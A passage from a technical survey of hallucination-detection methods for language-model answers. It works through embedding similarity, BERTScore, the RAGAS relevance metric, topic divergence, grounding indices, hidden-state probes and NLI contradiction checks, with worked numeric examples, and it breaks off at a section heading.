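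From this, Marín (2026) predicts in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that a wrong answer that shares its vocabulary, names and sentence frame with the right one, as with Sydney and Canberra, should land in the same region of the sphere, so the angle to the question cannot separate them. The cosine between question and answer reached an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request and they lie far from the correct ones. On TruthfulQA, where the false answers are popular misconceptions, the AUROC was only 0.365, which is far enough below 0.5 to show that the false answers tended to be closer to the question than the true ones. Style may be part of the reason, since Marín notes that the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged.

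Marín calls the prediction a working hypothesis and does not prove it formally. The hypothesis needs a qualification, because encoders usually start out as language models that have already learned many facts.

### Encoders for paraphrases and encoders for answers

An encoder trained on paraphrase pairs gives an answer a high score to the extent that it repeats the question's content, which favours "The capital of Australia is Sydney" over a bare "Canberra". An encoder trained on question-answer pairs learns to match questions with the kind of text that answers them, so a question about a capital scores highly with city names. This suits a question-answer check better because a correct answer doesn't have to resemble the question, but a wrong city such as Sydney can also score well. Many general-purpose encoders are trained on both kinds of pair.

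Developers can include wrong answers in an encoder's training data. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, fine-tuned encoders on telecom questions, each with a correct answer and a list of incorrect ones. The share of questions for which the encoder BGE-large ranked the right passage first rose from 69.1% to 70.7%, and to 72.7% with extra pretraining on telecom documents. The gain is small, and developers can't list the wrong answers to every question in advance.

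Encoders can also favour particular answers without such training. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) built pairs of sentences that were identical except for one name. One sentence contained the recorded answer, and the other contained a different name of the same type. They measured how much closer to the question the encoder placed the sentence with the recorded answer. They also used the word-prediction layer of the underlying language model to measure how much more likely the recorded answer was than the other name. The two measurements correlated in all eight encoders, from 0.21 for DPR, an older retrieval model, to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. A weaker correlation, between 0.13 and 0.30, remained when the sentence with the recorded answer expressed the wrong relation.

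So these encoders do register names, but they favour the answer that their language model rates as likely. This helps a hallucination check when the likely answer is true. For DPR, the prediction layer preferred the recorded answer in 15,929 of 20,000 candidate cases, or about 80%. Avigad and colleagues drew their test items only from those cases, so the study does not cover the other fifth, where the same bias should favour the wrong name. The model that wrote the answer has probably learned from similar text, so it may well make its mistakes on the same questions.

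### Numbers

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested numbers in the same way. One of its questions is "Who owns over 15% of the company?", and one candidate answer gives Alice a 20% stake while the other gives her 5%. An encoder gets the item right if the question has a higher cosine similarity with the 20% answer. Across 1,000 such items in 18 number formats, 13 encoders averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniLM scored 50.6% on the original items.

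Encoders built on large language models scored 56%, compared with 51% for the older type, and did much better on some formats. For example, NV-Embed-v2 reached 74.2% on numbers like 0.8. On four-digit integers, the average was 50%, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models overall, scored 52.3%.

These questions are easier than most factual ones in one respect, because they state the condition the number has to meet. By contrast, "In what year did Canberra become the capital?" contains nothing that favours 1913 over 1931, so even an encoder with perfect arithmetic would need to have learned the date to score the right year higher.

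### Negation

Weakness on negation varies more between models. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), which tests embedding models with controlled edits to sentences, negated versions misled the models in 29.17% of cases, and sentence-t5-large did best. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) has encoders choose between a sentence's paraphrase and its negation, and reports that larger models are generally better at this, with exceptions. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with "fuzzed" ones, whose edits should matter less. One encoder correctly placed the negations further from the original than the fuzzed sentences, while FastText, an older method, placed them nearer. The separation weakened as sentences got longer.

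All three tests compare statements with statements. Comparing a question with an answer raises a further problem that better encoding of "not" doesn't solve. Take the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and the answers "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". An encoder can separate the two answers perfectly without placing the true one nearer to the question. The false one may well score higher because it matches the question's wording more closely.

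### Repeated wording and length

*Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) describes several biases in the encoders that search engines use. *Literal bias* gives higher scores to texts that use the query's own words than to texts that paraphrase them, and *repetition bias* gives higher scores to texts that mention the key names more often. Both should raise the cosine similarity between a question and an answer that restates it before getting the fact wrong.

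*Brevity bias* is a preference for short texts over longer ones with the same evidence. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) finds that encoders score a single sentence containing the evidence higher than a document consisting of that sentence plus other material. The paper attributes this to pooling, because unrelated content "pollutes" the vector. The test used documents rather than model answers, but the computation is the same, so a correct answer with a paragraph of background can score lower than a wrong answer in one short sentence.

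Similarity scores for one-word answers are hard to predict. "Canberra" contains no distracting material, which should raise its score, but it also shares no words with the question, which should lower it. Which effect is stronger will depend on the encoder. The replies in the MetaQA test were bare names like this.

### BERTScore with a question as the reference

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares every token vector in a candidate text with every token vector in a reference, without pooling them. To compute *recall*, it finds each reference token's highest cosine with any candidate token and averages these maxima. To compute *precision*, it does the same for each candidate token against the reference. The final score, F1, is again the harmonic mean of the two.

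This example uses invented cosines and treats the question as the reference. To keep the example small, the question has only two tokens, "capital" and "Australia", and the answer has only "Sydney" and "Australia".

| Answer token | Cosine with "capital" | Cosine with "Australia" |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Australia | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The best match for "capital" is 0.5 and the best match for "Australia" is 0.9, so recall is 0.70. The best match for "Sydney" is 0.6 and the best match for the answer's "Australia" is 0.9, so precision is 0.75 and F1 is 0.72. If the answer is just "Canberra", with a cosine of 0.6 to both question tokens, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.60. The wrong answer scores higher because it repeats "Australia" from the question.

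When the question is used as the reference, recall measures how much of the question the answer repeats. Precision penalises anything in the answer that isn't in the question, including the fact that the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues tested the score by comparing the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems with references written by people, so their results don't apply to comparisons with a question.

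Two refinements do not fix this problem. The first, an optional weighting, makes rare words count for more, so "Australia" matters more than "is". The second spreads out the narrow range of raw scores by subtracting b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and dividing by 1 − b. If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.33. Rescaled scores are easier to read, but the order of the answers stays the same, so the AUROC does not change.

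### Questions generated from the answer

The answer relevance metric in RAGAS compares the original question only with questions that a language model writes from the answer, so it doesn't penalise the answer for adding something. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *RAGAS*, define the score as the average cosine over n generated questions:

answer relevance = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(q, qᵢ)

The metric was tested on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once normally and once when told to give an incomplete answer, and two people judged which answer was more relevant. The metric picked the same answer as the people in 78% of pairs. ChatGPT agreed with them on 52% of pairs when it scored each answer from 0 to 10, and on 40% when it ranked the two directly.

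With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the 78% is roughly 65% to 87%. The competing judge was a 2023 model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. More important for detecting hallucinations, the test compared complete answers with incomplete ones rather than true answers with false ones. Es and colleagues state that the metric does not take factuality into account.

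Ragas' current documentation, *Answer Relevancy*, describes the same method, with three generated questions by default, and still excludes factual accuracy. In its example, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place, and the correct answer, 15 January 1967, scores 0.917. As with "Sydney", a wrong year could score just as high. The metric can detect incomplete answers, however. In another example, the user asks where France is and what its capital is, but the answer mentions only western Europe. The generated questions will all be about location, so they will match the original less well.

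### Why a threshold does not transfer

A score of 0.7 may be high for one encoder and low for another. Roychowdhury and colleagues computed RAGAS answer relevance on 715 telecom questions, separating cases where the system retrieved the right passage from cases where it retrieved a wrong one. The table shows averages with the language model Mistral-7B.

| Encoder | Right passage | Wrong passage |
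|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| BGE-large, adapted to telecom | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| LLM-Embedder | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LLM-Embedder, adapted to telecom | 0.70 | 0.65 |

A threshold of 0.7 would pass the typical answer with the standard BGE-large even when the passage was wrong, and reject the typical answer with the adapted version even when the passage was right. The language model also matters. With an instruction-tuned Mistral and the adapted BGE-large, the average similarity was 0.36 whether the passage was right or wrong.

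The two columns never differ by more than 0.05. RAGAS also has a factual correctness metric, which compares the statements in an answer with a reference answer. With the standard BGE-large, average factual correctness fell from 0.77 to 0.24 when the passage was wrong. The answers had clearly become much worse, but their relevance to the question had hardly changed.

Marín compares encoders on the same 212 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one false answer that a person made up from memory. The average cosine within these pairs was 0.72 for MiniLM and 0.92 for gte-small. A developer who changes the encoder therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the new encoder ranks the answers just as well.

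### Off-topic and evasive answers

Relevance checks are still useful for detecting replies that don't answer the question. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a vendor's guide, argues that these are the most common failure in question-answering products, rather than wrong facts. The model may answer a related question, cover half of a two-part question or deflect. Plain cosine similarity can catch a reply on another subject, and the questions RAGAS generates can also expose an incomplete reply.

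Evasive answers are harder to detect with embeddings, because "I don't know what the capital of Australia is" repeats most of the question. RAGAS-style software detects them in a separate step that uses a language model instead of embeddings. A prompt reproduced in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* instructs the model to flag an answer as noncommittal if it is "evasive, vague, or ambiguous". NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, a reimplementation of the metric, sets the score to zero if every generation is flagged.

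Giving an honest "I'm not sure" the lowest possible score, zero, is reasonable in a measure of helpfulness but misleading in a hallucination check, because a confident, false answer such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could score above 0.9. A system that withheld answers with low relevance scores would favour models that guess.

Several commercial products use LLM judges instead of cosine similarity to measure relevance. IBM's *Answer relevance evaluation metric* uses one, and AWS prompts its judge to assess helpfulness, including whether the answer solves the user's task. Snowflake reports 99% precision and 66% recall for its relevance judge on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. DeepEvalEx's *Answer Relevancy Metric* labels each statement in an answer "yes", "no" or "idk", so an answer with three relevant statements out of four scores 0.75. If the question is about a new laptop's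 features, "The weather is nice today" gets a "no", but a false statement about the laptop's battery would still count as relevant.

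## Divergences and angles between embeddings

Software can compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, by the straight-line distance between them, or by turning them into probability distributions and measuring how far those diverge. Some checks add several of these measures together to catch what a single one would miss, but this can only help if the measures respond to different things.

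### A composite of four distances

The embedding divergence that Li and colleagues tested on MetaQA is a sum of this kind. If u is the embedding of the question and v the embedding of the answer, each with d entries, the score is

0.4 × D_cos + 0.2 × D_euc + 0.2 × D_angle + 0.2 × D_JS

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D_cos | 1 − cos(u, v) | Cosine distance |
| D_euc | ‖u − v‖ / (2√d), capped at 1 | Scaled straight-line (Euclidean) distance |
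| D_angle | arccos(cos(u, v)) / π | Angle as a share of 180 degrees |
| D_JS | JS(softmax(u), softmax(v)) | Jensen-Shannon divergence |

The last term needs some explanation. Softmax, the function that turns an NLI model's three logits into probabilities, here turns the 384 entries of a MiniLM embedding into 384 positive numbers that add up to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then compares two such distributions, P and Q, through their average M = (P + Q)/2:

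JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows when P gives high probability to outcomes that are rare under M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, is 1 for distributions that have no outcomes in common.

### Why the composite ranks answers as cosine does

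If both embeddings have length 1, all four terms depend almost entirely on the cosine. The angle can be computed directly from the cosine, and so can the Euclidean distance, since its square is 2 − 2cos(u, v).

The Euclidean term is also tiny. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, and the formula divides their distance by 2√384, or about 39.2, so the term never exceeds about 0.051 before weighting. The divisor would suit d-dimensional vectors whose entries can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, since two such vectors can be up to 2√d apart.

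The Jensen-Shannon term is smaller still. The squares of the 384 entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.05. Since e^0.05 is about 1.05, softmax gives most entries a probability within a few percent of 1/384 for any text. When two distributions are this close to uniform, their divergence is approximately ‖u − v‖²/(8d), which equals (2 − 2cos)/(8 × 384). Even for opposite vectors, this is only 0.0013, or 0.0019 with base-2 logarithms.

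The table works through the weighted terms for two cosines.

| Weighted term | Cosine 0.7 | Cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.1200 | 0.3200 |
| Euclidean | 0.0040 | 0.0065 |
| Angle | 0.0506 | 0.0872 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.175 | 0.414 |

The first three terms always fall as the cosine rises. The Jensen-Shannon term can deviate slightly from this pattern, but it is so small that it can change the ranking of two answers to the same question only if their cosines differ by less than 0.001. The composite therefore has practically the same AUROC as cosine distance alone, and its results on MetaQA are in effect cosine similarity results.

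Li and colleagues describe the weights as empirically tuned, but no set of positive weights would noticeably change the ranking. In their main text, they present the measure as a comparison of probability distributions by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the divergence term makes up less than 0.03% of the score in both columns of the table. Some software returns the square root of the divergence instead, which is larger (about 0.014 at a cosine of 0.7, before weighting) but still depends almost entirely on the cosine.

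### Embeddings that are not normalised

This argument requires vectors of length 1, and the standard MiniLM encoder produces them. The architecture shown on a Hugging Face page for a fine-tuned version ends in a "Normalize" step. Hugging Face's *RetrievalKit all-MiniLM-L6-v2 artifacts* also lists normalisation among the properties of its exported versions. Li and colleagues call the encoder a "SentenceTransformer" elsewhere in their appendix, which suggests they loaded it with the library that applies this step.

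Developers who load the encoder with the more basic transformers library have to pool and normalise the vectors themselves. Superlinked, a software vendor, warns that skipping this gives "garbage similarities that look plausible". If developers pool the token vectors but don't normalise the result, the cosine and angle terms stay the same because they ignore length. The other two terms depend on vector length, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) cautions that length may reflect word frequency or a particular model's scaling rather than meaning.

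The composite can then rank answers differently from the cosine. Suppose the question's vector has length 4. One answer's vector has length 8 and a cosine of 0.70 with the question's, and another's has length 4 and a cosine of 0.69. The composite is about 0.20 for the first answer and 0.19 for the second, so it places the second closer to the question despite the lower cosine. These reversals occur only when the cosines are similar or the vectors are very long, because the cosine and angle terms dominate at ordinary lengths.

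The encoder's input limit also needs checking. According to Superlinked, the encoder ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, but its tokeniser settings give a limit of 512, so some software accepts longer texts and cuts them without warning. A false sentence near the end of a long answer would then have no effect on any of the four terms. Li and colleagues set a limit of 64 tokens, which is enough for most answers that consist only of names.

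### Topics in sets of sentences

Applying softmax to an embedding produces numbers that add up to 1, but they are not the probabilities of anything. A set of sentences does have a natural distribution, namely the share of sentences about each topic. Halperin (2025), in *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, compares these shares between prompts and answers. The method has five steps:

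1. Write ten paraphrases of the user's prompt and sample four answers to each, which gives forty answers.
2. Split all prompts and answers into sentences and embed each sentence separately, here with the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.
3. Cluster the prompt sentences and answer sentences together and treat each cluster as a topic. The number of clusters is the point beyond which adding another barely tightens them.
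4. For each paraphrase, compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the topics of the prompt and those of its answers, and average the ten results.
5. Compute the *Wasserstein distance* between all prompt embeddings and all answer embeddings. This is the least total movement, weighted by each sentence's share of its set, that would turn one cloud of points into the other.

Prompt and answer sentences need to be clustered together because separate clusterings would produce topics that do not correspond. Averaging over paraphrases can also hide mismatches between prompts and their answers. Suppose two prompts each ask about Australia's capital and its parliament, but the answers to one cover only the capital and the answers to the other cover only the parliament. The pooled answers have the same topic shares as the prompts, although neither set of answers matches its own prompt.

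The Wasserstein distance does not use the clusters, so it can register a shift in content within a topic. The final score combines the two measures:

S_H = (0.7 × JS + 0.3 × W) / H(P)

Here JS is the average from step 4, W is the Wasserstein distance, and H(P) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ is the entropy of the prompt topics. Entropy is 0 bits if every sentence is about the same topic and 1 bit if the sentences are split evenly between two topics. Halperin divides by H(P) so that prompts do not get high scores merely for covering many topics.

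A prompt might give equal space to the capital and the parliament. In its answers, a quarter of the sentences are about the capital, a quarter are about the parliament, and half are about the weather.

| Topic | Prompt | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Parliament | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Weather | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The KL divergence from the average is 0.415 for the prompt and 0.208 for the answers, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.31. With a Wasserstein distance of 0.8 and a prompt entropy of 1 bit, the score is 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.46.

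If the answers instead cover only the two requested topics, and cover them equally, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 even if every answer names Sydney as the capital. Only the Wasserstein distance could then reflect the error, and it has the same weakness as the embeddings it uses.

The formula can also fail on short questions. Ten paraphrases of "What is the capital of Australia?" may all fall into one cluster, which makes the prompt entropy 0 and the score undefined. The method suits long prompts with several parts, like the ones Halperin used.

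### Results on seven prompts

Halperin tested the method on two sets of prompts, seven in total, using gpt-4o. The first set ran from a factual summary to speculative fiction. The second ended with a request to analyze how quantum chromodynamics, a theory from 20th-century physics, influenced Baroque music, so any straightforward answer has to be invented.

| Prompt | JS | Wasserstein | Prompt entropy | Score |
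|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A: Hubble telescope, 150 words | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| Set A: plot of *Hamlet* | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.83 | 0.33 |
| Set A: fictional ethical dilemma | 0.66 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.59 |
| Set B: Hubble telescope, 100 words | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.87 | 0.19 |
| Set B: Keynes and Hayek compared | 0.17 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 0.14 |
| Set B: trends in AI | 0.12 | 0.74 | 1.92 | 0.16 |
| Set B: physics and Baroque music | 0.09 | 0.73 | 2.58 | 0.11 |

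In the first set, the score rises with how much invention the prompt calls for, as Halperin predicted. In the second set, the forced hallucination has the lowest score and the factual summary has the highest, so a system that flagged high scores would flag the factual summary about the telescope before the imaginary history of music.

Halperin concludes that the score measures stability, not factual correctness, and attributes the low value to a consistent "evasion strategy". A simpler explanation is that the model followed its instructions. The prompt specified the content in detail, including quark confinement and figured bass, so an answer that followed it would cover the same topics in about the same proportions. The prompt also asked for a researcher with a fictional name, which makes this a somewhat unusual hallucination. But the weakness is general, because any false answer that keeps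 to the topics of its prompt will have a low divergence.

Dividing by the prompt entropy changes the scores substantially. The fictional dilemma scores 29% higher than the first Hubble prompt before the division and about twice as high after it. The division also reverses the order of the economics and AI prompts. Halperin chose the weights 0.7 and 0.3 so that the Jensen-Shannon part would contribute about 60% of the score on average, and reports that calibrating on either set gave nearly the same weights. The Jensen-Shannon part does contribute about 60% in the first set, but only 23% to 45% in the second.

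The KL divergence of the answer topics from the prompt topics is meant to measure how much new material the model introduced. It was 19.6 for the fictional dilemma and only 0.015 for the forced hallucination. It is infinite if any topic occurs in the answers but never in the prompt, as the weather does in the example above. Software usually avoids this by replacing the topic's zero probability in the prompt with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on that number.

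Halperin combines this divergence with S_H in a "Semantic Box", which sorts responses into four types by whether each measure is high or low. No single threshold fits Halperin's own examples, since the second Hubble prompt illustrates high instability with a score of 0.19, while *Hamlet* illustrates low instability with 0.33. Halperin acknowledges that no fixed threshold will work across tasks and recommends calibrating on labelled examples from the field where the system will be used.

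The experiments use one model and seven prompts, and they illustrate how the measures behave but do not test how well they detect hallucinations. Nobody labelled the individual answers as right or wrong, so there is no AUROC. Forty sampled answers per prompt is also a lot for a method that Halperin calls lightweight. For systems that answer from documents, Halperin proposes replacing the prompt sentences with sentences from the documents, so that answers are compared with the relevant facts, but leaves testing this to future work.

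Unlike the four terms in the composite, topic divergence is still a different measure from distance between embeddings. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared what human project managers and Llama 3.1 8B said next in the same conversations. The humans' contributions were further from the preceding conversation in MiniLM's embedding space, but the model's were further away in topic distribution, whether the number of topics was set to 5, 30 or any of three values in between. *Unequal Voices* (2025) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between topics to measure how differently language models write about different identity groups. It also tests whether differences in individual topics could be due to chance, which would be a useful addition to Halperin's method.

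### The angle to the question and the angle to the source

When a system has a source document, it can compare the answer with both the question and the source. Marín does this with the *Semantic Grounding Index* (SGI), where θ is the angle between two embeddings:

SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source)

An answer that is 60 degrees from the question and 40 degrees from the source has an SGI of 1.5. One that is 40 degrees from the question and 50 degrees from the source has an SGI of 0.8. The idea is that an answer that draws on the source should move towards it, while one that ignores the source should stay close to the question, so values below 1 are suspect.

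Unlike a single cosine, the ratio indicates a possible cause of the problem. It is not necessarily a better detector, and on HaluEval its average AUROC of 0.805 was below the 0.941 that Marín found for the cosine with the question alone. Marín also defines the kind of unfaithfulness that SGI is meant to detect as an SGI below 1, so whether people would call those answers unfaithful has to be established separately.

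SGI can miss answers that stray from both the question and the source. An answer at 80 degrees from the question and 75 from the source scores 1.07 and passes, even though it has little to do with either. For this reason, Marín limits the index to answers that stay near the question. SGI can also miss an answer that copies the source's wording but changes a fact. If the source is a paragraph about Canberra's history as the capital, the same paragraph with "Sydney" in place of "Canberra" would probably be much closer to the source than to the question.

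The average embedding of a long document may also be far from an answer that rests on only one of its paragraphs, and an encoder limited to 256 word pieces would not process any text beyond that limit. Comparing the answer with the relevant passage avoids both problems, if the system can find that passage.

### The direction from question to answer

Marín's second measure needs no source document. It uses a set of verified question-answer pairs to learn which way embeddings usually move between a question and a good answer. For a question q and an answer r, with embeddings normalised to length 1, the direction of movement is

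δ(q, r) = (r − q) / ‖r − q‖

Averaging δ over the verified pairs and normalising the result gives a reference direction μ. The *Directional Grounding Index* (DGI) of a new answer is the cosine between μ and the direction from the question to the answer. It is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

The DGI can separate answers that have the same cosine with the question. For example, if the question is at (1, 0), answers at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have a cosine of 0.6 with it. The unit vectors from the question to these answers are (−0.45, 0.89) and (−0.45, −0.89). If the reference direction is (−0.6, 0.8), the DGI is 0.98 for the first answer and −0.45 for the second.

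A single reference direction may not suit every subject, so Marín also defines a local version that averages only the verified pairs whose questions are closest to the new one. In the experiments, Marín uses the 15 closest pairs.

Marín expects DGI to detect invented content whose vocabulary is foreign to the question. For example, an answer that explains the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 as a way to correct protein folding brings in terms such as "chaperones" and "refolding". False content in a familiar template should be much harder to detect. A false description of the database command GROUP BY, for instance, can explain what the command does, how it works and when to use it in the same pattern as a true one. Like the plain angle, DGI should fail to separate Sydney from Canberra.

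### Directions learned from right and wrong answers

A possible weakness of DGI is that its reference direction, which comes only from good answers, may describe what answers in general have in common rather than what distinguishes correct ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar distinction in the *hidden states* of language models, the vectors that a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

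Researchers constructed two directions from fifty science questions. The first is the average movement from a question with an empty answer to the same question with its correct answer. The second is the average movement from wrong answers to the correct one. They then used each direction to answer four-option questions from the ARC-Challenge dataset. Across three small models, the first direction gave 26% to 35% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the second gave 45% to 67%.

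The first direction was the more consistent of the two across training questions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it mostly captures "answer-ness", the change that occurs when any answer follows a question. The exception was one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, where both directions worked fairly well. The experiment used hidden states of language models, so it does not prove that DGI has the same problem, but DGI is constructed much more like the first direction than the second.

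A simplified example shows how labelled wrong answers help. Suppose hidden states have two entries, one for the topic and a much smaller one that tends to be positive for correct answers. The question is at (1, 0), "Canberra" at (0.9, 0.1) and "Sydney" at (0.9, −0.1). Both answers have a cosine of 0.994 with the question. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on hidden states with labels for right and wrong answers, can learn to ignore the first entry and use the second. Cosine similarity can't be adjusted in this way because its formula is fixed.

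The probe can only use information that the vectors contain. Hidden states are promising because they come from the model that has or has not learned the answer. A language model may have learned enough about Australia that its hidden states for the two cities differ in a way that relates to the truth, even if it sometimes writes the wrong city.

Probes can be quite specific to the task they were trained on. Armstrong and colleagues computed separate directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions. The cosines between them were mostly below 0.17 and never above 0.31, so one task's direction is a poor guide to another's. The science direction detected wrong answers on ARC-Challenge with an AUROC of 0.693 with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the probability that the model assigned to each answer. But when the researchers used it to choose among five freely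 written answers to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. The researchers attribute this failure to the format, since the direction came from short, uniform answers.

A probe can also learn to detect style instead of truth. Marín trained a simple classifier on the sentence embeddings of TruthfulQA answers and obtained an AUROC of 0.731, but attributed this to differences in style between the true and false answers. Armstrong and colleagues report their largest gains on the same dataset, where a direction learned from TruthfulQA examples raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81%. Style could account for part of that gain too.

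### Removing the question from the answer

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, try to make probes work on new subjects. Their method, question-answer orthogonal decomposition (QAOD), starts with the hidden states at the last token of the question, h_Q, and at the last token of the answer, h_A. It splits h_A into a part that points along h_Q and a part at right angles to it, and keeps the second:

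v⊥ = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²] h_Q

If h_Q = (2, 0) and h_A = (3, 4), the dot product is 6 and ‖h_Q‖² is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) from h_A and leaves (0, 4). Cosine similarity with the question depends on the discarded part, which a question-answer check treats as the signal and QAOD treats as noise that varies with the subject.

The method then selects 15 layers of the model. Within each layer, it keeps the entries that best separate hallucinated answers from correct ones in the training data. It scores each entry by the squared difference between its averages in the two groups, divided by the sum of its variances in those groups. A small neural network makes the final classification from the selected entries.

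Yao and colleagues trained probes on three general question-answering datasets and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, without further training. Across four language models, QAOD reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78. SAPLMA, an earlier probe that uses only the answer's hidden state, reached 0.55 to 0.64. A version of QAOD that also includes the question's hidden state did best on the datasets it was trained on, but reached only 0.65 to 0.74 on BioASQ.

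The projection seems to help for the intended reason. Between the general datasets and BioASQ, the part of the answer's hidden state that lies along the question shifted most, and the remainder shifted least. But tests with different inputs to the probe show that the comparison with SAPLMA overstates how much the projection contributes. All the probes in this table select entries by the same method.

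| Input to the probe | AUROC on BioASQ, Qwen3-14B | AUROC on BioASQ, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, projected with a random direction | 0.642 | 0.726 |
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.724 |
| Question and answer, no projection | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| Question only | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| Answer without its question part (QAOD) | 0.767 | 0.775 |

For the larger model, an answer-only probe with this selection method already reaches 0.724, compared with 0.636 for SAPLMA. The projection adds another 0.05, but it beats giving the probe both hidden states by only 0.014. The projection helps the smaller model considerably more.

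SAPLMA's results also vary a lot with the random starting point of training, and the main comparison uses only one. Averaged over five starting points, SAPLMA reached 0.724 on the larger model, only 0.044 below QAOD. On the smaller model it averaged 0.514, which made the gap even wider than in the main comparison.

The question-only row is the most surprising, because that probe has no information about the answer. It would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score, yet it does better on both models than SAPLMA did in the main comparison. It presumably detects the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong. This is useful for deciding when to be cautious, but it does not check the answer. QAOD's higher scores suggest that it adds some information about the answer, although AUROC across many questions does not measure how much. A more direct test would compare QAOD's scores for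 right and wrong answers to the same question.

QAOD takes only about 0.013 seconds per answer, or 2% of the time needed to generate the answer. But it requires labelled training data and access to the model's hidden states, so it can't check answers from a model that is available only through a company's interface. Cosine similarity, Halperin's topic measures and Marín's two indices need only the texts.

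## Contradiction scores from an entailment model

Unlike an embedding measure, an NLI model can compare "Sydney" directly with "Canberra", but only if the text paired with the answer contains the right city. The simplest setup uses the question as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, so the model has no fact to compare the answer with.

### The question as premise

Li and colleagues describe this set-up in the appendix to their MetaQA study, where the AUROCs were only 0.574 and 0.504. Their NLI model was bart-large-mnli, a version of the language model BART that Facebook trained on MultiNLI.

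Weak results like these are expected, because an answer can contradict only a question's *presuppositions*, which are what the asker takes for granted. "What is the capital of Australia?" presupposes only that Australia has a capital. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both compatible with that, so an accurate NLI model should give both a contradiction score near zero.

An answer can contradict a question only by denying something the question presupposes, and such answers are often correct. Suppose a user asks, "When did Sydney stop being the capital of Australia?" A good reply is that Sydney was never the capital. Even a perfectly accurate NLI model would flag this reply because it contradicts the presupposition, and would pass an invented year because it is consistent with it.

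In practice, the scores will still vary from answer to answer, but that variation may reflect only the answer's length, wording or topic.

### Turning question and answer into one statement

A sound check has to merge the question and answer into a statement, which serves as the hypothesis, and use a source passage, a reference answer or another sampled answer as the premise. Both changes are necessary because if the question remains the premise, even a full statement is neutral towards it, and the single word "Sydney" makes no claim that a source could contradict.

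For most questions, software can easily merge the question and answer into a statement by replacing the question word with the answer and adjusting the word order. But Chen and colleagues show this failing on "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", where a rule-based converter replaced "who" with the name instead of putting the name at the end. They instead trained T5-3B, a text-to-text model with three billion parameters, on 86,000 question-answer pairs, and it placed the name correctly.

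*Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) avoids this step with a fixed template: "The answer to 'What is the capital of Australia?' is: Sydney". The template needs no extra model and can't garble the sentence, but the NLI model must interpret a question embedded in a statement.

Mistakes in conversion can hide a wrong answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question was how old the vice president of the United States was, and the system answered "Mike Pence". The converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which was true at the time and which many sources would support. The statement did not mention age, so the NLI model could not catch the error. With a long question about Theodore Roosevelt's party, the converter copied part of the question and left out the answer.

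The premise may need rewriting too. A full passage is much longer than the premises in most NLI training data, but a single sentence taken from it may contain references, such as "the series", that are unclear without the rest of the passage. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second T5-3B model to *decontextualise* the sentence containing the answer, or rewrite it so that it can be understood alone. For example, this model changed "The series" to "The series The Good Place". When it failed to change "The work" to "The Art of War", the NLI model rejected the correct answer that Sun Tzu wrote the book.

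### How well the converted check worked

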